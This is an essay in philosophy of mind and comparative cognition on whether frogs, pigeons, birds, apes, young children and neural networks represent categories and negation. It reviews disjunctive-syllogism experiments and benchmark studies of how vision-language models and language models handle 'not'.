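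Karen Neander avoids this result by looking at the system that produces the state. The frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to that. But selection can have favoured it for responding to things that are small, dark and moving, which is what Neander thinks R represents. On her view, B likewise represents red. A frog can still be wrong, as when one with certain brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand. Her theory also settles which link in the causal chain R represents. The frog responds to the fly *by* responding to the light, and not the other way round, so R represents the small, dark, moving thing rather than the light.

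Neander's account treats the causal chain better than the other theories do, but it doesn't show that Millikan is wrong about the frog. Ancestral frogs snapped at small dark things, and food kept them alive, so both played a part in selection. Neander's description is more useful for explaining how frogs see, and Millikan's for explaining why snapping helped them survive. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many attempts to settle the frog's case is convincing.

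Perhaps nothing about the frog settles whether R represents *fly* or *small, dark, moving thing*. A person can separate the two because she draws different conclusions from them, such as that a fly has wings. If the frog uses R only to snap, it has no use for the difference. R could still be wrong, since Millikan and Neander agree that it is wrong when it occurs in front of something large and inedible, though they disagree about which of its other occurrences are mistakes.

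### More shades than concepts

Humans, like frogs, may have states with content but without concepts. Gareth Evans had human perception in mind when he brought the notion of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in 1982. A description of what someone believes should normally use only concepts that she has. If a woman believes that her car is in the drive, it would be wrong to report her belief in terms of particle physics. Evans denied that this restriction applies to the information perception supplies.

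Christopher Peacocke worked out what nonconceptual content might be. Surfaces, with their colours and textures, could fill the space around a perceiver in many ways. Her experience fits some of these ways and not others, and it is correct if the space is filled in one of the ways that fit. A theorist needs many concepts to specify this content, but the perceiver doesn't need them to have the experience. For example, she may see that a table is a certain distance away without seeing it as a distance in inches or centimetres.

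Evans's best-known argument concerns colour. A woman who can tell two blue paint chips apart may have no concept of either exact shade. She sees more shades than she has concepts for, so she can't need a concept of each shade to see it.

McDowell replies that she does have such a concept and can express it by saying "that shade" while she looks at one of the chips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) sets out several answers to him. McDowell accepts that a concept must be available for later thought, so she should be able to recognise the shade again, at least for a while. But she may not be able to, because people remember colours much less precisely than they can tell them apart. Some of McDowell's allies have therefore weakened or dropped the recognition requirement.

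Riki Heck also objected that the woman can think "that shade" only because she already sees the shade, so seeing it should explain how she comes to have the concept. Bill Brewer answers for McDowell that having the experience *just is* having a thought with "that shade" in it, and that neither comes first. But even if people have a concept for every shade they see, it doesn't follow that they need these concepts to see. McDowell's reply blocks an argument against his view but doesn't give us a reason to accept it.

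Peacocke now relies more on the example of infants and other animals. They seem to see a brown tree in green grass much as we do, and if they lack the concepts, at least part of the content of our own perception is nonconceptual too. He once held that a creature must have some concepts before it can have nonconceptual content, but he changed his mind after José Luis Bermúdez argued against him. If his current view is right, a system could represent its surroundings without having any concepts.

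This argument assumes that infants and animals lack the relevant concepts. Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, reports that opinion has shifted strongly towards the view that perception is nonconceptual, but argues that some of what perception produces is conceptual, even in animals. On his view, perception picks out an object, tracks it and assigns it to a category, and the result has the structure of a simple proposition whether or not the animal can reason with it.

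Quilty-Dunn thinks that having a concept is just storing a certain symbol in memory. He imagines a creature that stores symbols fit to serve as premises but has too little working memory to draw the conclusions. If a chip enlarged its working memory, it could start reasoning at once, so he thinks it had the concepts all along. Brandom would say it had only labels before the chip. Quilty-Dunn explains how a creature could have a concept it can't use, but he still needs to explain what makes the stored symbol mean *dog* rather than *dog or fox*. If he can't appeal to inferences, he has to rely on causes or functions, which leave the frog's case undecided.

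### Sellars on picturing

In 1956 Sellars held that all awareness of sorts and facts depends on language. Nelson explains in *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities* that Sellars later applied his account of meaning to representational systems that are not languages, including the minds of animals. In *Mental events* (1981), Sellars argued that a state of an organism represents something only if it belongs to a system of dispositions by which the organism maps its surroundings and its own place in them.

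Sellars called the relation between such a map and the world "picturing". A map pictures a wood because the arrangement of its parts corresponds to the arrangement of the trees and paths, and because the wood had the right kind of influence on the map. In a 1960 paper, he imagined a robot that scans its surroundings as it moves about and records them on tape. The record pictures the surroundings even though the robot has never made a claim in a conversation.

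A map can represent a thing as blue without a part that stands for blueness. Sellars made this point with an invented language called Jumblese, which O'Shea presents in a simplified form. The letter "b" stands for an object. Bold type represents the object as blue, italics represent it as red, and a capital letter represents it as triangular. The language has no separate words for these properties. An animal's brain might likewise represent a berry as red by the *way* it represents the berry, so the animal wouldn't need a general term like the empiricists' abstract idea.

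Picturing requires more than discrimination. The light on Brandom's wand goes on and off, but it isn't part of a map that includes the wand. A squirrel that remembers where it buried its nuts seems to have such a map, and the map is wrong if the nuts are under another tree. Some robot vacuum cleaners would come close to qualifying too, since they map the rooms and track their own position on the map.

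Maps are poor at representing what is not the case. If a gazelle's map has no lion at the waterhole, this may be because there is no lion or because the gazelle hasn't looked. Sellars distinguished "Aristotelian" representational systems, which contain something like "not", "or" and "all", from "Humean" ones, which lack them. A Humean animal that pictures smoke may then picture fire, because the two have occurred together in the past. But it can't represent the general fact that where there is smoke there is fire, or consider what would follow if there were no smoke.

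Millikan also thinks that representations correspond to the world by having a matching structure. *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature* describes her and Brandom as equally inspired by Sellars, although their views are very different. She developed Sellars's idea that representing is part of nature, while Brandom developed Sellars's idea that meaning is a matter of reasons.

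### Price on two kinds of representation

Huw Price thinks these two lines of work are about different things and that the shared word "representation" makes this hard to see. An *e-representation* is supposed to vary with some condition in the environment, as the needle of a fuel gauge varies with the petrol in the tank. An *i-representation* is a representation because of its role in a system of inferences, as claims are in Brandom's account. Price sees no reason to expect everything of one kind to be of the other kind too.

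The word "not" supports Price, because it greatly affects what follows from a sentence but does not have the function of tracking anything in the world. He would say much the same about "ought" and "probably". The frog's state R, by contrast, tracks something but plays no part in reasoning. When a competent observer uses the word "red", it both tracks something and plays a part in reasoning.

On this view, a system that sorts things into y and not-y can represent y in the tracking sense without having the concept. Whether it also represents not-y depends on whether its other response has its own function, as a guard's silence may. Neither response is an i-representation until the system can use it as a reason for or against something else.

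The distinction removes some verbal disagreement, but it leaves open how the two kinds of representation are connected in a single creature. When John looks at a tie in daylight, the state that tracks its colour helps cause his claim that it is green. If tracking and inferring were wholly separate, it would be hard to see why that state makes his claim more reasonable than a lucky guess. Price can answer that John and his customers know that his reports are reliable and use this knowledge in their reasoning. A frog has no such knowledge about R, so it cannot conclude from repeatedly snapping at pellets that something is wrong with its eyesight or with the flies.

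## Experiments on animals and young children

Unlike frogs, which inherit their way of sorting, pigeons can learn groupings that their ancestors never needed. In the 1970s, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues showed pigeons slides of everyday scenes. Pecking could bring grain only if the picture contained a tree. The pigeons learned to peck mostly at the slides with trees. Others learned to pick out slides with water or one particular person.

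"Natural concepts in pigeons" reports that pigeons trained to sort slides by whether they showed a tree could sort new slides about as well as old ones. The new slides were the important test, because pigeons can memorise hundreds of slides. No single feature seemed to explain the result, since some of the trees were bare or far away, and many of the slides without trees showed green plants.

A pigeon could also combine several features, learning that green patches, branching lines and rough textures each make grain a little more likely, and pecking when together they make it likely enough. New slides contain the same features in new combinations, so it would sort most of those correctly too. An animal that sorts this way should also make mistakes when something outside the category shares those features. When D'Amato and Van Sant trained capuchin monkeys to pick out slides with people in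 them, the monkeys also responded to a piece of watermelon, apparently because many of the slides with people had reddish patches.

William Vaughan divided slides of trees into two arbitrary groups and rewarded pigeons for pecking at only one group. Every so often, he swapped which group was rewarded. After many swaps, the pigeons needed to see only a few slides before they changed how they responded to the rest. What a pigeon learned about one slide affected how it responded to others, so it was doing more than attaching a fixed response to each slide. But the only thing a slide's group determined for the pigeon was whether pecking would be rewarded.

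### Same and different

Two pairs of identical pictures may have nothing in common except that the pictures in each pair match, whereas slides of trees look somewhat alike. John Magnotti and his colleagues taught nine Clark's nutcrackers, which belong to the crow family, to respond one way to pairs of identical pictures and another way to pairs of different ones. They used only eight pictures, which make 8 identical pairs and 56 pairs of different pictures if the order counts. With new pictures, two birds did as well as in training, and four more did clearly better than chance. Pigeons and monkeys trained on eight pictures did worse. Black-billed magpies, also in the crow family, later did well too.

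Sceptics reply that an animal could do this by responding to how varied a display is. Michael Young and Edward Wasserman tested the idea on pigeons that had learned to sort displays of 16 small icons, either all the same or all different. They measured variety by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the icons that are of type i. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits, eight of one type and eight of another have 1 bit, and sixteen different icons have 4 bits. When the pigeons saw mixed displays, they gave the "different" response more often the higher the entropy was, without a sharp jump at the first odd icon. They also tended to treat two different icons as "same", presumably because two different icons have an entropy of only 1 bit. Most people who did a similar task answered "different" as soon as one icon differed.

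The nutcrackers did better than these pigeons because they could sort displays of just two pictures. But an identical pair always has an entropy of 0 and a different pair always has an entropy of 1 bit, so the nutcrackers' success can't show whether they noticed that the two pictures were the same or only that the display was uniform. A fairly simple texture detector could also register uniformity.

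### Matching one pair to another

In a more demanding test, an animal must match pairs to pairs. Anna Smirnova and her colleagues gave this test to two hooded crows and two amazon parrots. The birds first learned identity matching, choosing the card that matched a sample in colour, shape or number. Nelson reports that they were right 79% of the time with new cards, and 82% of the time when the cards matched only in size, which they had not been trained to match.

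In the relational task, the correct card shared no colour or shape with the sample. If the sample showed a blue cross and a green square, for example, the bird had to choose a yellow triangle with a red circle over a yellow triangle with a red triangle, because the sample's two shapes differed from each other. The birds had never practised this, and the experimenters didn't reward correct choices more than wrong ones. The birds still chose correctly 73% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

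Nelson uses this result to argue, on largely Sellarsian grounds, that some animals have concepts:

1. Only a creature with concepts can be aware of abstract relations.
2. A creature can do relational matching only if it is aware of the relations *same* and *different*.
3. Some crows and amazons can do relational matching.
4. Therefore some animals without language have concepts.

Premise 1 adapts Sellars's claim that all awareness of sorts and resemblances depends on language. Sellars thought the world contains only particulars, so sameness is not a thing anyone can point to. Nelson concludes that a creature can be aware of sameness only by having representations that group or operate on its other representations, but he sees no reason why the grouping or operating representations must be words.

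An inferentialist will object that being aware of a relation is not enough, because a crow can choose the right card without inferring anything further from the fact that the two shapes differ. Nelson mentions a related objection, that animals lack logic, and leaves a full answer for later work. Laurence and Margolis's survey shows that there is no agreed criterion for settling whether premise 1 is true.

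Some philosophers would reject the argument regardless of the evidence from birds, because they think that concepts require language. *Is Language Necessary for Acquiring Conceptual Capabilities?* replies that the claims behind this view imply that nobody could ever acquire a concept. If that is right, those philosophers have to give up the requirement, and whether animals have concepts becomes a question for experiments.

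Premise 2 is the most doubtful. Nelson accepts that a bird could do identity matching by picturing alone. It could represent large shapes one way and small shapes another, and follow a rule to find the feature that only one of the two choice cards shares with the sample. But he thinks picturing can't represent sameness. If a map put two names close together to show that two things were the same, it could no longer use closeness to show that things were near each other.

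However, a map can use other features. In Nelson's own example, a road map, a circle's position shows where a city is and the circle's size shows how many people live there. A bird's map could likewise have a spare feature that shows how varied a card is.

Nelson has a better argument, which he takes from Frege. If someone hands you a pack of cards and asks whether they are different, you can't answer until you know whether she means different in suit, in value or in something else. One set of cards that Nelson draws to illustrate the birds' task makes the same point:

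| Card | Colours | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| sample: red circle, yellow circle | different | same |
| wrong choice: green square, green cross | same | different |
| right choice: green square, blue cross | different | different |

A bird that went by overall variety would choose wrongly here, because the sample and the wrong card each vary in one respect and the right card varies in two. But a bird that registered variety in colour and variety in shape separately could choose correctly. Both choice cards vary in shape, so only colour distinguishes them, and the right card, like the sample, varies in colour. This is Nelson's rule for identity matching, applied to variety instead of size. He could answer that registering variety in colour already means representing a relation between representations, but he would then have to say the same of any machine that computes the entropy of the colours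 on a card.

Premise 3 is fairly secure for these four birds, because they could not have learned the answers from rewards during the test. But four birds is a small sample, and they could have scored 73% with a strategy that works on only some of the cards. Chimpanzees have also done relational matching, after training with symbols.

### Lenses and grapes

Even if the birds are aware of sameness, a follower of Sellars can still say that only a creature with knowledge has concepts, and that a creature can know something by looking only if it knows that its perceptions are reliable. Nelson follows James O'Shea in weakening the requirement about reliability. On O'Shea's reading, a child meets it if she can tell in practice when things are as they look and when they aren't, as John the tie seller learned to do.

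Nelson thinks some chimpanzees can do this too. Krachun and her colleagues checked that their chimpanzees preferred large grapes to small ones, then let them see how two lenses worked. The experimenters put a large grape behind the lens that made it look small and a small grape behind the lens that made it look large. The chimpanzees chose the grape that was really larger, even when the experimenters moved the containers out of sight, so they weren't just keeping track of where the large grape went.

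The chimpanzees might have learned to avoid the magnifying lens. To check, the experimenters put a large grape behind that lens and a medium one behind plain glass, where it looked exactly as big as the right choice had looked before. The chimpanzees now chose the grape behind the magnifying lens. All of them passed every test with lenses. Five out of seven passed when tinted filters changed the colour of the food, and half passed when a mirror changed how many pieces there seemed to be. In an earlier experiment without a demonstration of the lenses, only five of fourteen had passed.

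These are good controls that exclude the simplest rules. A chimpanzee could still have learned what size to expect from each combination of lens and appearance, much as people learn to judge distances in a car's wing mirror. That would be a useful way to correct for a lens. But John also holds back from a claim he is inclined to make, whereas the chimpanzee may never have been inclined to claim that the small grape was large.

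Nelson also combines results from different animals. He knows of no experiments that test birds on appearance and reality, and the chimpanzees he cites for relational matching had learned to use symbols. So his evidence doesn't yet include an animal that has passed both tests without symbol training.

### Two cups

Josep Call designed a task for great apes that, unlike relational matching, seems to require an animal to use one fact to rule out another. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups, shows the ape that one cup is empty, and lets it choose. Many apes choose the other cup, and so do some monkeys, dogs, ravens and grey parrots. This looks like the inference logicians call disjunctive syllogism: A or B; not A; therefore B.

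Mody and Carey (2016), in *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, point out that an animal could choose correctly in two simpler ways. It might avoid the empty cup and go to the other. Or it might think "maybe here" about each cup separately, rule out the empty one, and search the other because food might still be there. Either way, seeing that the first cup is empty doesn't make the animal more confident that the second contains food.

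Call has evidence that apes choosing between cups don't just avoid the empty one. He hid food in one of two cups while a third cup stood untouched on the table. After the apes had seen that one cup of the pair was empty, they preferred the other cup of the pair to the untouched one. But they could still have been thinking "maybe here" about each cup of the pair and nothing about the third.

Mody and Carey tested 24 toddlers aged 23 months with two buckets and a ball. The toddlers went to the correct bucket on 78.5% of trials and did no better on later trials than on earlier ones, so they probably hadn't learned the answer during the experiment. *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy* (Feiman, Mody and Carey, 2022) reports five further studies of the same question in infants.

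Mody and Carey describe two older experiments in which subjects could show whether they became more confident about the last hiding place after finding the others empty. In one, chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-olds could look into three tubes before choosing one. If they found the first two empty, they had no need to look into the third, but the chimpanzees chose it without looking on only 14% of such trials, and the children on 5%. In the other, children aged four to six and dogs searched behind three screens. After finding nothing behind two, the children hurried to the third, but the dogs slowed down, as if they were losing hope.

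None of this requires the subject to think "not". Mody and Carey suggest that the subject may cross out a location, a much more limited operation than negation, or have the positive thought that the cup *is empty*. The second suggestion is close to Bermúdez's proto-negation, with *empty* in place of *absent*.

### Four cups

Mody and Carey used four cups in two pairs to distinguish "not here, so there" from "maybe here, maybe there". Behind a screen, an experimenter hid one sticker in cup A or B and another in C or D. A second experimenter then chose a cup, say A, which turned out to be empty. The child could then choose one cup and keep any sticker in it. A child who makes the inference will choose B, because it must contain a sticker, whereas C and D each have an even chance. A child who thinks "maybe here" about each cup will avoid A but choose B only a third of the time.

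The children first did training trials with three cups. The experimenter hid one sticker in a single cup and another in one of a pair, so nobody had to rule anything out to see which cup was certain. Mody and Carey tested 24 children in each age group:

| Age | Chose the certain cup in training | Chose the certain cup in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
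| 5 | 72% | 76% |

Children chose the empty cup on only 3 of nearly 400 test trials. But the youngest children chose among the other three cups at random. In training they had done better than chance, so they could follow two hidings and wanted to find a sticker on their first try. Four cups may have been too many for them to keep in mind, or they may have lacked the concept *or*. Mody and Carey point out that children of the same age had also failed with the three tubes, which are easier to remember.

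Brian Leahy and Susan Carey later described a strategy that changes how we should read these numbers. Suppose a child can't think of a place as only a possible location for a sticker. She guesses where each sticker is and treats her guesses as facts. When she sees that A is empty, she switches to B if she had guessed A. She now believes that there is a sticker in B and another in whichever of C and D she guessed. She has no reason to prefer one to the other, so she will choose B half the time.

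So the results should be compared with 50% as well as with 33%. Judging by Mody and Carey's averages and test statistics, only the five-year-olds were clearly above 50%. The three-year-olds' 58% could easily be due to chance, and the four-year-olds' 64% is borderline. But this strategy doesn't explain the youngest children's choices well, because they chose B on only 36% of trials.

Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw (2020), in *When can young children reason about an exclusive disjunction?*, raised another possibility, that a child might avoid the empty cup and stay with the pair somebody has just touched. They therefore added trials in which the child saw someone remove a sticker from the first cup. The second cup in that pair must then be empty, so the child should switch to the other pair. Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*,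 report that children don't do this reliably until age five. When the first cup was empty, though, even two-and-a-half-year-olds stayed with the right pair on 72% of trials.

*Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?* (2026) gives evidence against interpreting that 72% as a sign of an ability that Mody and Carey's version had hidden. Older two-year-olds failed the version with three containers, in which they only had to prefer a container that certainly held a reward to ones that might. If they can't do that, their success with four containers probably has another explanation, such as staying with the pair that somebody touched.

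Language seems to help. *Logical language and the development of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism* reports that two-and-a-half-year-olds passed the four-cup task when they heard a sentence with a negation instead of seeing an empty cup. They chose the right cup on 54% of trials, above 33% but barely above 50%.

Three-year-olds have also passed a test that used gumball machines instead of cups. The preprint *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism* describes 73 children who had to work out which of two machines must produce the gumball they wanted and which only might. They reliably chose the right machine, and the preprint concludes that this kind of reasoning develops before children understand the words for it. *Three-year-olds Ability to Reason using Disjunctive Syllogism*, a conference abstract that seems to describe the same experiments, reports only that the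 ability is beginning to appear.

Some psychologists think that much younger children can make the inference. Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and his colleagues showed infants of 12 and 19 months two objects whose tops looked the same. Behind a screen, a cup scooped up one of the objects, leaving only that object's top visible. When the other object came out from behind the screen, the infants could work out which one was in the cup, and they looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong one. Like the monkeys that found coconut where they expected apple, the infants seem to have noticed a clash with an expectation, but they had to form theirs by ruling out one of the objects.

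*A Continuity in Logical Development* reports that toddlers make these inferences in several kinds of task, but notes that they might do so without using an "or". They could instead keep a list of possibilities, only one of which can be true, and cross one off when they learn that it is false.

### Apes, baboons and a parrot

When animals do the four-cup task, experimenters now usually include both kinds of trial. In some the first cup is empty, so the animal should stay with that pair. In others it contains food, so the animal should change to the other pair. Several strategies predict different results:

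| Strategy | Stays after an empty cup | Changes after a cup with food |
|---|---|---|
| makes the inference every time | 100% | 100% |
| chooses any remaining cup at random | 33% | 67% |
| stays with the pair that was touched last | 100% | 0% |
| divides its choices according to the odds | 50% | 100% |
| follows the rule "stay if it was empty, change if it had food" | 100% | 100% |

In the fourth row, once A turns out to be empty, the animal knows that B is certain to have food, while C and D each have an even chance. If it divides its choices in proportion to these chances (1 : ½ : ½), it will choose B half the time.

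Engelmann (2022) gave 16 chimpanzees the same series of tasks as the children. The chimpanzees passed with two cups but not with three. With four cups, they stayed on 48% of trials after seeing an empty cup and changed on 85% after seeing one with food. This is closest to the fourth row, which describes an animal that understands that what is in one cup depends on what is in the other, but does not treat certainty as special. Engelmann likewise thinks that explanations without deduction fit the results best.

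Stephen Ferrigno and his colleagues let olive baboons make both choices themselves, which is more like looking for food in the wild. Four of the nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. Jones and Call report that after an empty cup, three of these four stayed with the same pair more often than chance, and two did so on significantly more than half of the trials. After finding food, the three changed pairs at about the rate expected by chance. A habit of moving to the next cup along would help an animal after an empty cup, but would make it change pairs less often than chance after finding food, so this habit doesn't fully explain the baboons' choices.

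The best result comes from Griffin, a grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg and her colleagues tested. He passed the three-cup and four-cup tests and did better than five-year-old children. Further trials ruled out that he had learned to choose the cup beside the empty one. But he is only one bird, and he had spent years learning English words from his trainers, so his results can't show how parrots without that training would do.

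Jones and Call tested 19 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. When an experimenter removed the first cup, the apes stayed in 40% of trials if it was empty and changed in 69% if it held food, barely better than choosing at random. One young orangutan did far better when she chose both cups herself, staying in 92% of trials after an empty cup and changing in 89% after finding food.

The orangutan could have been following the rule in the last row of the table. To find out, Jones and Call added trials in which they put both pieces of food in the same pair while the apes watched. An ape should now stay with a pair after finding food and change pairs after finding an empty cup. When the orangutan had the first choice in these trials, she always began with the right pair, but she sometimes left it after finding food, as the rule would predict. Even on ordinary trials, the apes as a group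 no longer did better after an empty cup or after one with food. Jones and Call conclude that the four-cup inference is probably beyond great apes, at least in this task. They add that the mixture of trials may have overloaded the animals, or that an ape able to reason might have settled on a rule to save effort.

Chimpanzees do better when they have only two cups to think about. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, a chimpanzee chose a cup, then the experimenter opened the other one and took it away. The chimpanzee could keep its choice or take a half-sized piece of food instead. It took the half-sized piece more often if it had seen food in the other cup. An animal that treated its first guess as a fact might also do this, because seeing the food elsewhere could make it give up the guess. Another finding is harder to explain this way. Chimpanzees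 that hadn't seen which of two containers held the food tried to keep both within reach, which an animal sure of its guess would have little reason to do.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe these results. *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* (2025) credits great apes, baboons and grey parrots with some understanding of propositional logic. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* (2026) reports that apes seem to work out whether a breadstick they can't see is whole or broken, but calls it debatable how far animals infer what they can't observe. Griffin's result gives the first view some support. The chimpanzees' choices, however, require only that an animal expect food more strongly in one cup after seeing that the other cup in the pair is empty. It could do this without being able to think "not" about anything except a hiding place.

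## Tests of negation in artificial systems

An experimenter can only infer from an ape's choices what it expects to find in a cup. With an artificial network, she can also read the numbers inside it and change them. Take a network that sorts photographs of animals into three classes: *dog*, *cat* and *horse*. Its last layer gives each class a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

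pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the score for class i. Suppose a photograph gets scores of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

These three probabilities always sum to one, even when the network is shown a teapot. "Not a dog" can only mean "cat or horse", because the network has no other classes. Softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores, so a teapot with scores of −4, −5 and −6 gets exactly the same probabilities as the dog.

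Engineers can instead give each class its own yes/no output, which depends only on that class's score:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

The two methods give these results:

| Picture and scores | Method | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (2, 1, 0) | softmax | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| dog (2, 1, 0) | separate outputs | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| teapot (−4, −5, −6) | softmax | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
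| teapot (−4, −5, −6) | separate outputs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With separate outputs, the network can give "no" for all three classes. It can also give "yes" for both *dog* and *cat*, as it does for the first picture. That would be right if the picture showed one of each, but the network might do the same for a single animal. With softmax, raising the probability of one class lowers the others, but this alone is not a reason to give up a claim.

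The teapot's low scores are also a matter of luck. A network trained only on pictures of animals has not been trained to give teapots low scores, and it might give this one a high score for *dog*. Engineers therefore sometimes add a detector of unfamiliar inputs. A simple one rejects any picture whose highest probability is below some threshold, but with softmax the teapot in the table would pass as easily as the dog. Another kind measures how much the network's internal response to a picture differs from its responses to the training pictures.

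A good detector of this kind would flag the teapot as unfamiliar, but being unfamiliar is different from not being a dog. A hairless dog may be unfamiliar, and a tabby cat is familiar but isn't a dog. What counts as unfamiliar depends on what the engineers showed the network, much as what counts as foreign to a T cell depends on which proteins were in the thymus. Like the tomato machine's nozzle circuit, the network can't apply its "no" to a new property, such as being asleep.

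### Pictures and captions

Researchers can test whether a system that accepts sentences handles "not" or "no" combined with any word it has learned. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, has one network for images and another for captions, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of a picture and its caption closer together and pushes other pairs apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with several captions and picks the closest.

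In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP and related models pictures with four captions each, only one of which was correct. One picture showed a motorbike but no person. The correct caption stated that there was no person. The three wrong captions stated that there was a person, that there was a person but no motorbike, and that there was no motorbike.

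Most of the models scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The original CLIP had the best result, 39%, on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. An appendix gives only 16% for what seems to be the same model and collection, so the exact score is uncertain. Models with up to seven times as many parameters did no better. Two models built for medical images did markedly worse at deciding whether an X-ray showed a certain condition when one of the two options contained "not".

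On another collection, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the correct caption mentioned only things in the picture, but 3% when it mentioned only something absent. Guessing would have scored much higher. CLIP apparently matched the nouns and ignored the "no", so for a picture of a motorbike it would choose "no motorbike" over "no person". Alhamoud and colleagues also found that CLIP's embeddings of captions with and without a negation overlapped.

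ConCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on captions with negations, failed differently. It separated negated captions from the rest, but gave all the negated ones nearly the same embedding, whatever object they mentioned. The embeddings encoded the presence of a negation but not what it applied to. A negation operator has to preserve both, or "no dog" and "no cat" will have the same content.

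Alhamoud and colleagues blame the training data, since people who caption pictures rarely mention what isn't there. They tested this by retraining CLIP on about ten million pictures with new captions, which a language model had written to include absent objects. They also made a version with added multiple-choice questions, and a comparison model that they retrained on the same pictures with the ordinary captions. These are the results for COCO:

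| Retraining of CLIP | Correct caption chosen | Right picture among first five, for captions with a negation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 39.2% | 48.0% |
| ordinary captions | 34.7% | 54.5% |
| captions with negations | 47.3% | 57.8% |
| captions with negations and multiple-choice questions | 54.4% | 51.9% |

The middle column supports their explanation, because training on ordinary captions made CLIP worse at choosing captions and training on negated ones made it better. The further rise to 54.4% is harder to interpret, since the model had by then practised the kind of question used in the test. Even then, CLIP chose the wrong caption almost half the time. In the last column, most of the improvement came from ordinary captions.

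*Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the problem comes partly from how these models compare images with text, and not only from a shortage of data. This is plausible, because "no dog" is true of pictures of beaches, teapots and cats, and it is unclear where to place the embedding of a caption that fits nearly every picture. LLaVA, a model that passes the output of a CLIP image network to a language model, did much better on the multiple-choice questions. But LLaVA differs from CLIP in both respects. Its language model was trained on far more text with negations, and it processes the picture and the captions together instead of comparing two embeddings.

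*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that answer questions about pictures. On a set of 7,379 questions with two possible answers each, the models did substantially worse when the question contained a negation. As model size increased, performance first got worse, then improved beyond a certain size.

### What is not the capital of Spain?

Language models have been trained on many sentences containing "not", so their mistakes with negation are less likely to come from a lack of examples. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to negation. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones, except after training to follow instructions. In the newer paper's tests, models' accuracy differed sharply depending on whether a negation was a prefix or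 the word "not", even though the meaning was the same. Someone who had mastered negation would presumably treat "impossible" and "not possible" alike.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested whether a model gives a different answer when a question contains a negation. If it answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?", it should name something else when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" They built about 105,000 pairs of questions like these, some of them about pictures or invented worlds, and used half of them for the final test. They counted only cases in which the model had answered the original question correctly:

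| Model | Changed its answer | New answer was of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 97.8% |

Even the best model gave the same answer to both questions more than a third of the time. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer. This is surprising, because anyone who is sure that Madrid is the capital should find it easy to avoid saying "Madrid".

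These questions are strange, which is one reason for caution. A person might take "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a slip and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but didn't require them to be natural. Still, a model that treated every such question as a slip would repeat its answer every time, and none of these models did. Models might also do better if they wrote out their reasoning first.

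Researchers keep changing the tests, so it is hard to tell whether later models handle negation better. Within the Gemma 3 family, the larger models did better, but the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than the largest Gemma. The problem persists in recent systems, but not necessarily in all of them, since neither commercial model is its maker's strongest.

### How "not" changes the answer

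In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of two possible next words, in this case perhaps "mammal" and "frog". Without the "not", the models gave the right word the higher score at least 91% of the time. With the "not", they did so only 45% to 58% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

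But in at least 95% of the pairs, the "not" did move the two scores in the right direction, though often too little to change which word came first. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to later layers, which raised the score of a word that usually goes with the topic, like "frog" with "amphibian". When they stopped these layers from drawing on earlier words in the prompt, the models got 64% to 69% of the negated prompts right.

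In two of the models, the middle layers lowered the scores of words related to the negated one and also built a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" raised the scores of "solid" and "liquid". If a model raised only "solid", it would be replacing a negation with a contrary. Raising both words comes closer to negation, though the model must still have learned the alternatives.

Yoon and colleagues found a less discriminating process in their models. In Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, "not" changed the internal activity at the end of the prompt in a similar way whatever the question was about. This change weakened the retrieval of the original answer, strengthened the information about what kind of answer was needed, and favoured certain stock answers of that kind (for capitals, perhaps "Paris"). The model did not reliably adjust these preferences to the answer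 it had to avoid, so it was especially likely to give the original answer anyway when that was also a stock answer.

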